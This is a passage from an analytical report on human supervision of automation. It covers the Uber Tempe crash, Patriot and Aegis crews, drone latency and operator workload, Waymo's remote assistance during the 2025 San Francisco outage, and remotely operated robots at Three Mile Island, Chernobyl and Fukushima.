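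After that second, the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, but only if doing so would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British test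 organisation, ran a standard car of the same model at a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

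Investigators of the Uber crash named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. They cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. But the crash is poor evidence for the half-hour limit on attention, because a show was already playing on her phone when the car reached the public road. Her behaviour fits better with over-trust and a belief that nobody would check on her.

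That belief would have been reasonable. Uber filmed its drivers, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber did not record how many checks it made, so nobody can tell what share of the operators it checked were breaking the rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

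Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet to simplify the note-taking, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person would have made it harder for the driver to watch television, and might have spotted Herzberg.

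### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley borrows the design researcher Donald Norman's phrase "dangerous middle ground" for automation that is good enough to take people out of direct control but not good enough to work without them. The machine still needs human help at critical points, but the people who are supposed to provide it are no longer ready.

If a machine makes E dangerous errors a year and its supervisor catches a share c of them, there will be E × (1 − c) accidents a year. The invented figures below show what can happen as the machine improves and its supervisor pays less attention.

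| Dangerous errors a year | Share the supervisor catches | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 50 | 70% | 15 |
| 20 | 40% | 12 |
| 8 | 0% | 8 |

Halving the machine's errors makes this system more dangerous, because the share that the supervisor misses triples from 10 to 30 per cent, and uncaught errors rise from 10 to 15 a year. Leaving aside harmful interventions, a supervisor can do no worse than catch nothing, so once the machine makes fewer than 10 errors a year, it is safer alone than the original machine was with a good supervisor. In this example, improving the machine can therefore make the system more dangerous only while the machine still makes between 10 and 100 errors a year. How much of that range is dangerous depends on how steeply the supervisor's catch rate falls, which will differ from job to job. A developer therefore cannot tell whether the whole system is safer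 just from knowing that the machine has improved.

In 2017, Hawley expected automation to remain in this middle ground for the foreseeable future, but he does not oppose using it. Crews under a massed missile attack can also trust the machine too little. He sets three conditions for using such systems prudently.

His first condition is that users accept that the machine can be wrong. They should build trust through experience and learn when it is justified, rather than being told to trust the system without question, as Patriot crews were. Uber partly met this condition, because its training covered the software's limitations and it instructed drivers to keep their hands above the wheel. But drivers also need to keep expecting failures after months without one, and an introductory course cannot ensure that.

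The second condition is a high level of expertise, which comes from practising on "tough cases". The Army's courses before 2003 aimed to get crews certified and relied on drills with a fixed correct response. Hawley says the resulting crews were as brittle as the software. For the third condition, Hawley wants developers to test systems with real operators while the design can still change. Military programmes usually fix detailed requirements at the start and leave most evaluation until the design is almost complete, when changing how people and machine work together is slow and expensive.

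Hawley bases these conditions on his long experience with one family of weapons, and he gives no case in which an organisation adopted all three and measured the result. He also gives reason to doubt the second condition. He writes that he is no longer sure what adequate training for a supervisor would be, and that it may be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system. Training can improve a person's understanding and skill, but it is much less clear that it can keep them alert through hours when nothing happens.

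Hawley finds some encouragement in what researchers call high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their staff keep looking for small signs of trouble even when things are going well. In his judgement, Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations in 2003 and still were not in 2017.

### Patriot in the Army and Aegis in the Navy

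The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis offer a similar range of modes, from manual identification to automatic engagement, but Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services taught their crews opposite habits.

Patriot crews learned in training to trust the system, and Army guidance from 2002 likewise made automatic engagement the default. The Navy gave people more of the work on Aegis, where several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft and can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning, and told them to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact if they could.

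The same manual told crews to assume that the contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply had come. This inference contributed to the loss of the Tornado. A service can teach its crews to doubt their equipment and still give them a rule that leads to the same mistake under pressure.

The comparison is good evidence that training and staffing affect how much people use their power to intervene, but weak evidence that the Navy's approach is safer. A cruiser has room for a larger team than a Patriot crew's van, and the two systems differ in both design and management. Aegis crews can switch on automatic functions separately, for example to query every aircraft in one area without also automating the decision to fire. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. The worst accident in either record, the Vincennes shootdown, happened under the Navy's approach.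 Ranking the two services by safety would again require counting the aircraft that each correctly left alone.

### Supervision in fact and in name

Despite these failures, supervision can work, as it did earlier on the Tempe trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the safety driver that its software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The public knows about this only because investigators examined data from the whole trip after the fatal crash.

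Uber's record suggests that its test drivers may have stepped in successfully many more times. They told investigators that, while the software was driving, they routinely met people crossing the road outside crosswalks, which the software was not designed to account for. Yet from September 2016 until the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in only 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in only two did the test car hit something. In one of those two, the driver had swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car, so the intervention may have prevented a more severe crash. The crash record cannot show whether the software usually coped with pedestrians in the road or drivers were catching its mistakes.

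A count of takeovers would help show how many accidents safety drivers prevent. Uber asked its drivers to mark each takeover as "Critical" on a tablet if the situation had been potentially hazardous, and for years California required companies that tested with safety drivers to report their disengagements. But not every takeover prevents an accident, because the car might have stopped by itself. To estimate how many accidents a driver prevented, engineers would have to replay each takeover in simulation and see what the software would have done. They would also have to count the takeovers that made matters worse.

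Counting only human errors is misleading for another reason. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in human performance should not be treated as a fault to be removed, because few of the usual engineering remedies would work without it. A written procedure, for instance, needs someone who recognises when it does not fit the situation. This is a fair objection to judging people by accident records alone, although their ability to improvise is of little use if they are not watching.

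Supervision depends first on the supervisor having enough time, the right information and the authority to act. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown had authority over the launchers but, in Hawley's account, either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Pilots of Boeing's 737 Max could override the new software that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, but Boeing had not explained it to them well. Investigators later found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed when it classified the hazard. In each case the organisation relied on a person without checking that the person could do what it expected.

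People can fail to step in even when they have plenty of time. Officials at the UK Post Office had years to question a faulty accounting system, and substantial evidence against it, but its errors still led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran post offices. The safety driver in Tempe had time, a clear view of the road and full authority to brake, but she wasn't paying attention, and Uber had the means to find that out. Hawley complains that the US military has often considered its requirement for "positive human control" met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls, a description that also fits a driver whom nobody checks.

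A nominal supervisor can be worse than none if designers remove other protections because they have one. Uber's software withheld hard braking partly because a driver was there to take over, and the company ran its tests without the Volvo's emergency braking. If Uber had kept those protections as well as the driver, her inattention might have mattered much less.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, with a break after two. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, ended action suppression and lowered the cars' top speed from 45 to 25 mph. A car braking from 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance it needs from 45 mph, so the person watching has more time to correct a mistake. In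 Uber's simulation, the revised software braked for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, without the driver's help.

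## Supervising vehicles from a distance: delay, workload and lost links

Unlike Uber's safety driver, who could see the road through the windscreen and had a brake pedal, a supervisor in another city sees the road on a screen after a slight delay and needs a working radio link to intervene. The same person may also be responsible for dozens of vehicles. The US military had these problems with drones long before robotaxis carried passengers.

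### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a child steps into the road in front of a remotely driven car. The car compresses its camera picture and sends it over a mobile network to the operator's screen. The operator sees the child and presses the brake pedal, and the command travels back to the car. If the picture takes 0.25 seconds to arrive, the operator reacts in one second and the command takes another 0.25 seconds, the brakes come on 1.5 seconds after the child appeared. At 50 km/h, the car travels nearly 21 metres in that time, about 7 metres more than if the same driver were at the wheel.

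A car moving at 50 km/h travels 6.9 metres during a half-second delay and 27.8 metres during a two-second delay. Once the brakes are on, it needs only about 14 metres to stop if it slows at 7 metres per second squared.

The quarter of a second in this example matches a delay reported by Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, whose remote staff advise its cars but do not drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at 0.25 seconds for staff abroad and 0.15 seconds for staff in the US. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles about such delays. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, gives average one-way delays ranging from 0.1 to at least 0.3 seconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 0.5 seconds. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving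 dangerous, but nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

Delay also makes steering unstable. A remote driver who sees the car drifting left turns the wheel to the right, sees no change and turns it further. By the time the first correction shows on the screen, the driver has already made the second, and the car swings too far. An operator can avoid this by making one small movement and waiting for the result, but there is little time to wait when an aircraft is about to touch down.

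### What the US military learned from drone crashes

The US Air Force flew its Predator drones over Iraq and Afghanistan from bases in America, through a satellite link. About two seconds could pass before a pilot saw the effect of moving the joystick. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directed a laboratory on people and automation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 2010 that trying to fly by hand despite such delays made operations significantly riskier. She attributed roughly half of all Predator accidents to pilot error.

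In the five years to September 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predator drones per 100,000 flight hours, about nine times its loss rate for the crewed A-10 attack aircraft. Aviation psychology researchers McCarley and Wickens cite a 2001 Defense Department finding that some drones had more than thirty times the mishap rate of crewed aircraft.

Estimates of the human share of drone accidents vary widely, and a single figure means little without its definition. The Defense Department's 2003 reliability study found human error in 17 per cent of drone mishaps. An Air Force study of 221 accidents in four services between 1994 and 2003 found human factors in 133 (60 per cent) (Aviation Today, 2005). "Human factors" is a broader term that can include confusing controls and poor training as well as pilot error. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2005), a study for the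 Federal Aviation Administration, found human factors in 21 to 68 per cent of accidents, depending on the type of drone. For most types, electrical or mechanical failure was a more common cause.

The share also changed over time. Mechanical faults accounted for 12 of 15 Predator mishaps from 1997 to 2003, whereas human factors accounted for 12 of the 15 costliest crashes from 2004 to 2006, according to an Air Force study reported by FlightGlobal. If each crash had one main cause, people were responsible for between 12 and 15 of the 30, which is close to Cummings's half. The overall mishap rate was falling and engines were failing less often, so the change does not show that pilots became worse. However, Lieutenant Colonel Robert Herz, who co-wrote the study, told the Associated Press that the Air Force had sent many pilots to war with "the bare minimum training required", according to Air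 & Space Forces Magazine.

Williams concluded that an analysis of the controls and procedures would have predicted many of these accidents. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, describes a 2006 crash in Arizona that happened after a display failed and the operators tried to move control from one console to the other. Both consoles had the same lever, but it adjusted the camera on one and the engine on the other. The pilot took over the second console without resetting the lever, which was in the position that cut off the fuel.

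Delay can't explain every drone crash on landing. For some drones, an "external pilot" stood beside the runway and steered by eye, and when the aircraft flew towards this pilot, left and right on the controls were reversed. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) lists this mismatch, which is unrelated to delay, as one of three recurring control problems. Even Predator landings usually avoided the delay of control from Nevada, because crews near the runway handled take-off and landing over a direct radio link. Crews in America took over for the mission itself.

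The Air Force responded by making automatic take-off and landing mandatory, as the Army had done from the beginning. Army operators trained for about ten weeks and commanded their drones by pointing and clicking on a screen, while Air Force pilots trained for two years to fly what Cummings calls the exact same vehicles with a joystick. Because an onboard computer has no link delay, the military addressed the danger of mixing human and machine control by automating take-off and landing, but it did not automate the whole mission.

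The reasoning behind the change is stronger than the evidence that it worked. Cummings gives no count of landing crashes before and after it, and the Predator's accident rate was already falling. Williams also lists the automation of flight control among his three recurring problems, so automatic flight led to accidents of its own.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

An operator who only points and clicks has time to look after more than one vehicle. Researchers in robotics call the number that one person can handle the fan-out. If a vehicle can be left alone for T minutes and each intervention takes S minutes, then

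fan-out = T / S + 1.

If each vehicle runs by itself for T minutes and then needs S minutes of help, one operator can supervise T / S + 1 vehicles, because the operator can help T / S others while the first runs alone. If each vehicle needs two minutes of help after every 60 minutes alone, one person can supervise 60 / 2 + 1 = 31 vehicles. If it needs that help after every five minutes, the result is 5 / 2 + 1 = 3.5, so in practice three.

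The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that each request arrives exactly when the operator becomes free. With 31 vehicles, the operator has no spare time. If the times between requests and the lengths of interventions instead vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation with exponential distributions gives an average wait for the operator of about eight minutes with 31 vehicles and about a minute and a half with 15.

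The operator also needs time to work out where the next vehicle is and what has gone wrong. If that takes 30 seconds, each intervention lasts two and a half minutes and the limit falls from 31 vehicles to 25. Tired or hurried operators may take longer, and at quiet times they face the vigilance problem that affected Uber's driver.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, an average of 43 cars per person. Under the formula, one person can handle 43 cars if, for example, each car needs half a minute of help after every 21 minutes alone. But Waymo's assistants take requests from a common pool instead of each looking after a fixed group of cars. This shortens the wait when requests are random, because somebody is usually free.

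Waymo's weekly totals allow a rough check of whether it has enough remote staff. With seventy people on duty at all times, its assistants work 11,760 hours a week, and its cars give about 400,000 rides, or 34 for each of those hours. If every ride produced one request, an assistant would have about 106 seconds to deal with each. Waymo says a typical exchange lasts only seconds, so on these assumptions its staffing would be ample on an average day. But the actual number of requests per ride is unknown, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene.

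All of these calculations assume that one car's need for help is independent of another's. A power cut breaks that assumption.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo (2026) reported in its filing to the state regulator that it detected some dark signals as early as noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours.

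Waymo started recalling some of its cars at about 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the requests for confirmation rose well above usual. Assistants fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and began parking or recalling its cars.

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 such retrievals. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and one car could stop several times. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary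 congestion.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on the emergency services. The agency filed it on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments as well as itself.

- Firefighters on their way to the burning substation found a Waymo in the road at about 2.20 p.m. and had to move it themselves.
- A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5.14 p.m. Staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5.28 and again at 5.55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
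- Another car fully blocked a street near a working fire. A dispatcher who rang the hotline at 5.43 p.m. was still on hold ten minutes later.

Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted the company directly. The head of the emergency department later said that the city's crews had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", as The Voice of San Francisco reported.

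The city found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked buses or trams, delaying one of them by 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which suggests that clearing the streets was as hard as deciding to stop. The agency thinks its staff missed many incidents because they were busy with the emergency. It admits that it cannot tell from its records how much of the harm came from stalled cars and how much from the outage itself.

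Three days afterwards, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) stressed that the cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The company said it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution during early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Waymo does not say how many of the 7,000 crossings needed a person's approval. That number would show whether the cars could handle dark signals on their own but requested confirmation too often, or whether they depended on human approval.

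Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". This seems right, though it understates the role of the design, which made cars wait in junctions for an answer. That was tolerable only while answers came quickly. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam requires somebody to move the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system handles each one separately.

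Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. As with the Predator's landings, much of the remedy was more automation. These changes make the same failure less likely, but an earthquake might produce thousands of simultaneous requests of some other kind. Staff at the hotline were also overwhelmed, and the software changes do not add people to answer calls. The city had already had trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in all, without an effective response. Waymo addressed the problem only after a text from the mayor.

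### What Waymo's remote staff can do

Waymo described its remote operation in a letter to Markey dated 17 February 2026. The company has four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half of the assistants in the US and half in the Philippines. Their tasks range from simple ones, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean, to more complex ones, such as suggesting a path round an obstacle. The car can reject a suggestion. A team based only in the US deals with collisions, police and towing.

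Waymo's remote assistants cannot steer a car in traffic. The company has built a tool that would let a US team member prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training. Tesla gives its operators more control. It told Markey that, as a last resort, they can take direct control of a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 mph. At that speed a car travels a little over 2 metres during a half-second delay, so the low limit removes much of the danger of remote driving.

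Waymo argues that delay matters little because its assistants do not handle emergencies and the car checks their advice against its sensor data. In response, Markey's staff cite a case that the NTSB investigated, in which an assistant gave a Waymo wrong information and the car then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Although one case cannot establish how often this happens, it shows that the assistant's judgement and the car's check can fail in the same situation, so they are not independent safeguards.

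### Cummings's five lessons

Cummings, now a professor at George Mason University, returned to the subject in a 2026 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* summarises her five lessons, which concern delay, the design of controls, workload, training and planning for emergencies. She sees robotaxi companies repeating the military's early mistakes in all five areas.

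She describes a Waymo operator who told a car to turn left because the video feed still showed a yellow light after it had turned red. She recommends moving the assistants closer than the Philippines, which would save about a tenth of a second each way, or 1.4 metres of travel at 50 km/h. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Most of that time must go to matching the request with an assistant, who then has to read it and reply. An answer about a yellow light that takes three seconds will be out of date even if it comes from Arizona. Having the car check the signal again just before it moves would help more.

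Cummings's point about controls also applies to military drones. Operators of one drone shut down the engine when they meant to launch a missile. Some companies now use video-game controllers to operate shuttle buses, and she thinks confusion about which mode the vehicle was in contributed to a recent crash in Orlando.

Her criticism is strongest on workload and emergency planning, where the San Francisco outage supports it. Her argument about training is harder to judge. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines hold local driving licences, learn the road rules of the places they serve and retrain every six months. Markey's office objects that no other company has a substantial share of staff without US licences. Neither side has published error rates for assistants with and without US licences, which would be better evidence than the licences themselves.

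In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should ask whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together, a more useful framing than the company's or the senator's. Waymo's published crash record is relevant because it covers cars that had this assistance. The company reports that over 127 million miles its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. However, crash counts do not record delays to ambulances.

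### When the link fails

A drone that loses contact with its crew follows a plan they loaded before the flight. It typically flies to a safe area and circles while trying to reconnect, and if that fails, it flies home or lands by itself. This works because the drone can keep flying without instructions and air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft out of its way. Robots in damaged reactor buildings had fewer options, since a broken cable could leave them stranded. Companies design driverless cars to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling off the road.

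Waymo says its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to stop. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) makes a wider promise that the company's driverless lorries should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway, if an assistant does not answer for any reason. The difference matters because in San Francisco Waymo blamed slow answers, not lost connections. A car that treats a lost connection as a failure but keeps waiting when an assistant does not answer can block a junction for as long as the queue for assistance lasts. A time limit after which the car must act without the answer would cover both cases, provided the car can find somewhere to go.

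### Rules for remote operators

The United States has no general federal standard for remote assistance, so each company sets its own limits on delay, workload and qualifications. An industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, published a voluntary best practice in 2023, and in 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against that guidance. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, operates under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets conditions on training and reporting.

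California has gone somewhat further. Zoox cites a state rule on training for remote staff, so Axios's report that no regulations govern their qualifications is too broad. The state also requires companies to report stoppages of two minutes or more, and has passed a law on how driverless cars must respond when emergency services tell them to keep out of an area. Waymo first claimed that its stoppage figures for the outage were confidential, then released them voluntarily while reserving the right to withhold such data in future. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its representatives apologised for the disruption but declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although two weeks earlier the company had published the numbers needed to calculate an average.

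San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. Waymo told the regulator that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for its current rule-making. Senator Edward J. Markey has announced a federal bill on where remote staff may work, how much delay is acceptable, what qualifications they need and what companies must report, according to his office. A limit on delay would be the easiest of these to enforce, but it would not have prevented the jams of 20 December. A rule on how long a car may wait for an answer, with a test in which several hundred cars request help at once, would address such jams more directly.

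## Why robots in damaged nuclear plants stayed under human control

Unlike a driverless car, a robot that loses contact inside a damaged reactor building may never be recovered, because radiation prevents people from going in to fetch it. Nuclear operators have sent robots into such buildings since the 1980s and have steered nearly all of them remotely. The robots they lost help explain why they chose to keep control from outside the building, but those losses are not failures of full autonomy.

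### Radiation, concrete and missing maps

Gamma radiation gradually damages semiconductors, so a camera or computer near melted fuel has a limited life. In *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi*, Asama (2024) describes a test in which four commercial cameras near a radiation source failed after 23 to 94 minutes, having absorbed between 141 and 224 grays. The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in a material. For gamma rays, one gray corresponds to roughly one sievert, the unit for doses to people, and a few sieverts in a short time can kill a person.

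The table shows how long a camera that fails at 150 grays would last in three places at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant where three reactors melted down in 2011.

| Place | Dose rate per hour | Time to reach 150 grays |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-pool floor of unit 2, 2026 | Up to 0.005 sieverts | More than 3 years |
| Inside the containment vessel of unit 1, 2015 | About 10 sieverts | 15 hours |
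| Inside the containment vessel of unit 2, 2017 | About 80 sieverts | Just under 2 hours |

The first figure comes from Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). A worker on that floor would reach Japan's annual radiation limit of 50 millisieverts in ten hours, whereas a robot could work there for years. Radiation inside the containment vessel, the sealed shell around the reactor, damages electronics much faster. The third figure corrects an earlier estimate of 650 sieverts an hour, which the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), based on interference in a camera picture. At that level, the same camera would have lasted 14 minutes.

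Thick concrete walls block radio, so many robots trail a cable, which can catch on debris and limits how far they can go. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes how KHG, the emergency organisation of the German nuclear industry, instead places a radio relay inside the building on a heavy tracked robot. But the relay is one more machine that can break down in a place nobody can enter.

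Explosions and melting also block routes with rubble and make the plant's drawings unreliable. Lamps help with the darkness, but a camera close to the floor shows little of what lies ahead. Operators have also been slow to learn about the worst areas. TEPCO did not publish a radiation measurement from inside one of the melted reactors until April 2026, according to Xinhua's *'Extremely high' radiation inside Fukushima nuclear plant's reactor* (2026).

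Radiation, rubble and darkness hinder both teleoperated and autonomous robots. Poor communication is mainly a problem for teleoperation, and a robot that could find its own way would suffer less from it. Missing maps and unfamiliar objects are harder on autonomy, because software has to recognise things its developers never saw, such as a bent ladder or a heap of melted metal. Autonomy also requires more onboard processors and sensors, which radiation can damage, unless the robot has a dependable link to a computer elsewhere. A teleoperated robot can leave most of its computing outside with the operator. Asama recommends mechanical parts without semiconductors where possible, which leaves little room for onboard computing.

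### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the basement of the reactor building was too radioactive for people to enter. In 1984 engineers lowered in Rover, a remotely controlled vehicle built at Carnegie Mellon University, which sent back pictures and later collected concrete samples. The university also built a stronger and more complex machine called Workhorse, but the clean-up crew never used it in the basement. Workers standing on a shielded platform above the reactor removed most of the melted fuel with long-handled tools.

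At Chernobyl in 1986, Soviet crews used remotely controlled machines to push radioactive graphite and fuel off the roofs beside the destroyed reactor. Some machines got stuck in the rubble, and radiation disabled others. More than 3,000 soldiers then cleared much of the rest with shovels, many working on the roof for only a minute or two. Working robots would have spared the soldiers a dangerous dose, but the machines failed because of their wheels and electronics, so better decision-making software would not have helped much.

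### Quince and the first robots at Fukushima

Japan developed nuclear emergency robots after a fatal accident at a fuel-processing plant in 1999. Kawatsuma, Fukushima and Okada (2012) report in *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* that these robots could not work when the tsunami struck on 11 March 2011, and attribute this more to organisation than to hardware, because nobody had a scheme ready for deploying them. The first robots to enter the reactor buildings, on 17 April, were two American PackBots, small tracked machines that measured radiation, temperature and oxygen.

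Quince, a Japanese robot that could climb stairs, reached the plant on 20 June. It weighed 26.4 kilograms and could travel at 1.6 metres a second (Nuclear Engineering International, 2012). While its developers were preparing it, TEPCO staff practised as operators in a laboratory, according to Nagatani, Kiribayashi and Okada. The developers had fitted a communication cable because radio did not reach far enough inside the buildings.

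Quince's first mission, on 24 June, was to install a water gauge in a flooded basement. It failed because the robot could not get round a stair landing narrower than the team expected. On 8 July it surveyed the lower three floors of unit 2, but later that month obstacles on the stairs cut short a survey of unit 3. On 20 October it completed a survey of the fifth floor of unit 2, but its communications failed on the third floor on the way back, and it never returned (Asama, 2021, *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning*).

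More autonomy might have saved Quince. The robot had just driven up the same stairs, so software that could retrace the route might have brought it back without an operator. But retracing the route might also have pulled a trapped cable tighter. The builders of the next two Quince robots added a way for one to connect to the other by radio if a cable broke.

Kawatsuma reports in *Nuclearized Robotics* that Japanese teams used more than 20 robots in several dozen operations during the 2011 emergency response, and that two did not come back. He counts no accidents caused by radiation. This fits the table above, because those robots worked in the buildings around the reactors and did not enter the containment vessels. Asama later listed communication failures, operators' mistakes and radiation among the reasons robots were lost at Fukushima, but he does not say how many were lost to each.

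Some work at the plant was reportedly fully automated. In June 2013 the construction company Kajima announced that it had completely automated the transport of highly radioactive debris from unit 3. Unmanned trucks carried the debris about a kilometre to a storage facility, where unmanned forklifts moved it along a route of about 800 metres with a 7 per cent slope and a three-point turn. Asama gives no breakdown rate, so the only evidence is the company's own statement. Unlike in the indoor surveys, the trucks followed the same outdoor route repeatedly, engineers could measure that route in advance, and a recovery vehicle could probably reach a truck that stopped.

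### The containment vessels in 2015 and 2017

In April 2015 TEPCO sent two robots, one after the other, into the containment vessel of unit 1. The robots, which Asama calls shape-changing crawlers, could straighten to pass through a narrow pipe and then fold into a U shape to drive across a metal grating. Operators steered them by cable. Their task was to film and measure radiation and temperature around the outside of the pedestal, the concrete structure that supports the reactor. The first got stuck after about ten metres, and TEPCO cut its cable and left it. The second went round the other side and collected its measurements, but TEPCO abandoned it too after radiation degraded one of its cameras.

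In February 2017 TEPCO tried to look beneath the reactor of unit 2. A cleaning robot went in first to clear deposits from a rail leading to the pedestal, but operators withdrew it after about two hours because its camera picture was darkening. A week later they sent in a robot nicknamed Scorpion, which could raise a camera on its tail. It measured radiation and temperature on the way, but jammed on the same rail a few metres short of the pedestal and stayed there, so it could not inspect the area beneath the reactor.

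Simpler equipment then did better. In January 2018 TEPCO pushed a telescopic rod through the opening, lowered a camera from it and filmed what appeared to be fuel debris, the solidified mixture of melted fuel and metal, on the floor beneath the reactor. Crews could pull the rod back out by hand. At unit 3, where the containment vessel held more water, a small swimming robot on a cable had found similar debris in July 2017 and returned. Operators remained in control in every case, and the better results came from choosing a route that avoided the grating and the rail.

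### From 0.9 grams to a 22-metre arm

TEPCO began trying to retrieve debris from unit 2 in August 2024 with a telescopic device like a fishing rod. Workers near the containment vessel pushed it in and adjusted its position by hand, while others watched through cameras and operated the gripper remotely. The first attempt stopped almost at once because workers had connected the push pipes in the wrong order. In September the cameras at the tip stopped sending pictures. After replacing them, TEPCO recovered about 0.7 grams in November, and a second trial in April 2025 brought out about 0.2 grams more.

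On 2 October 2026 TEPCO inserted a much larger robotic arm (Jiji Press, *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*, 2026). The arm is about 22 metres long, weighs 4.6 tonnes and can reach far more of the vessel than the earlier device. The institute responsible had been developing the technology since 2017 (IRID, *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation*, 2026). TEPCO had postponed the insertion four times (Iwaki Minpo, 2026).

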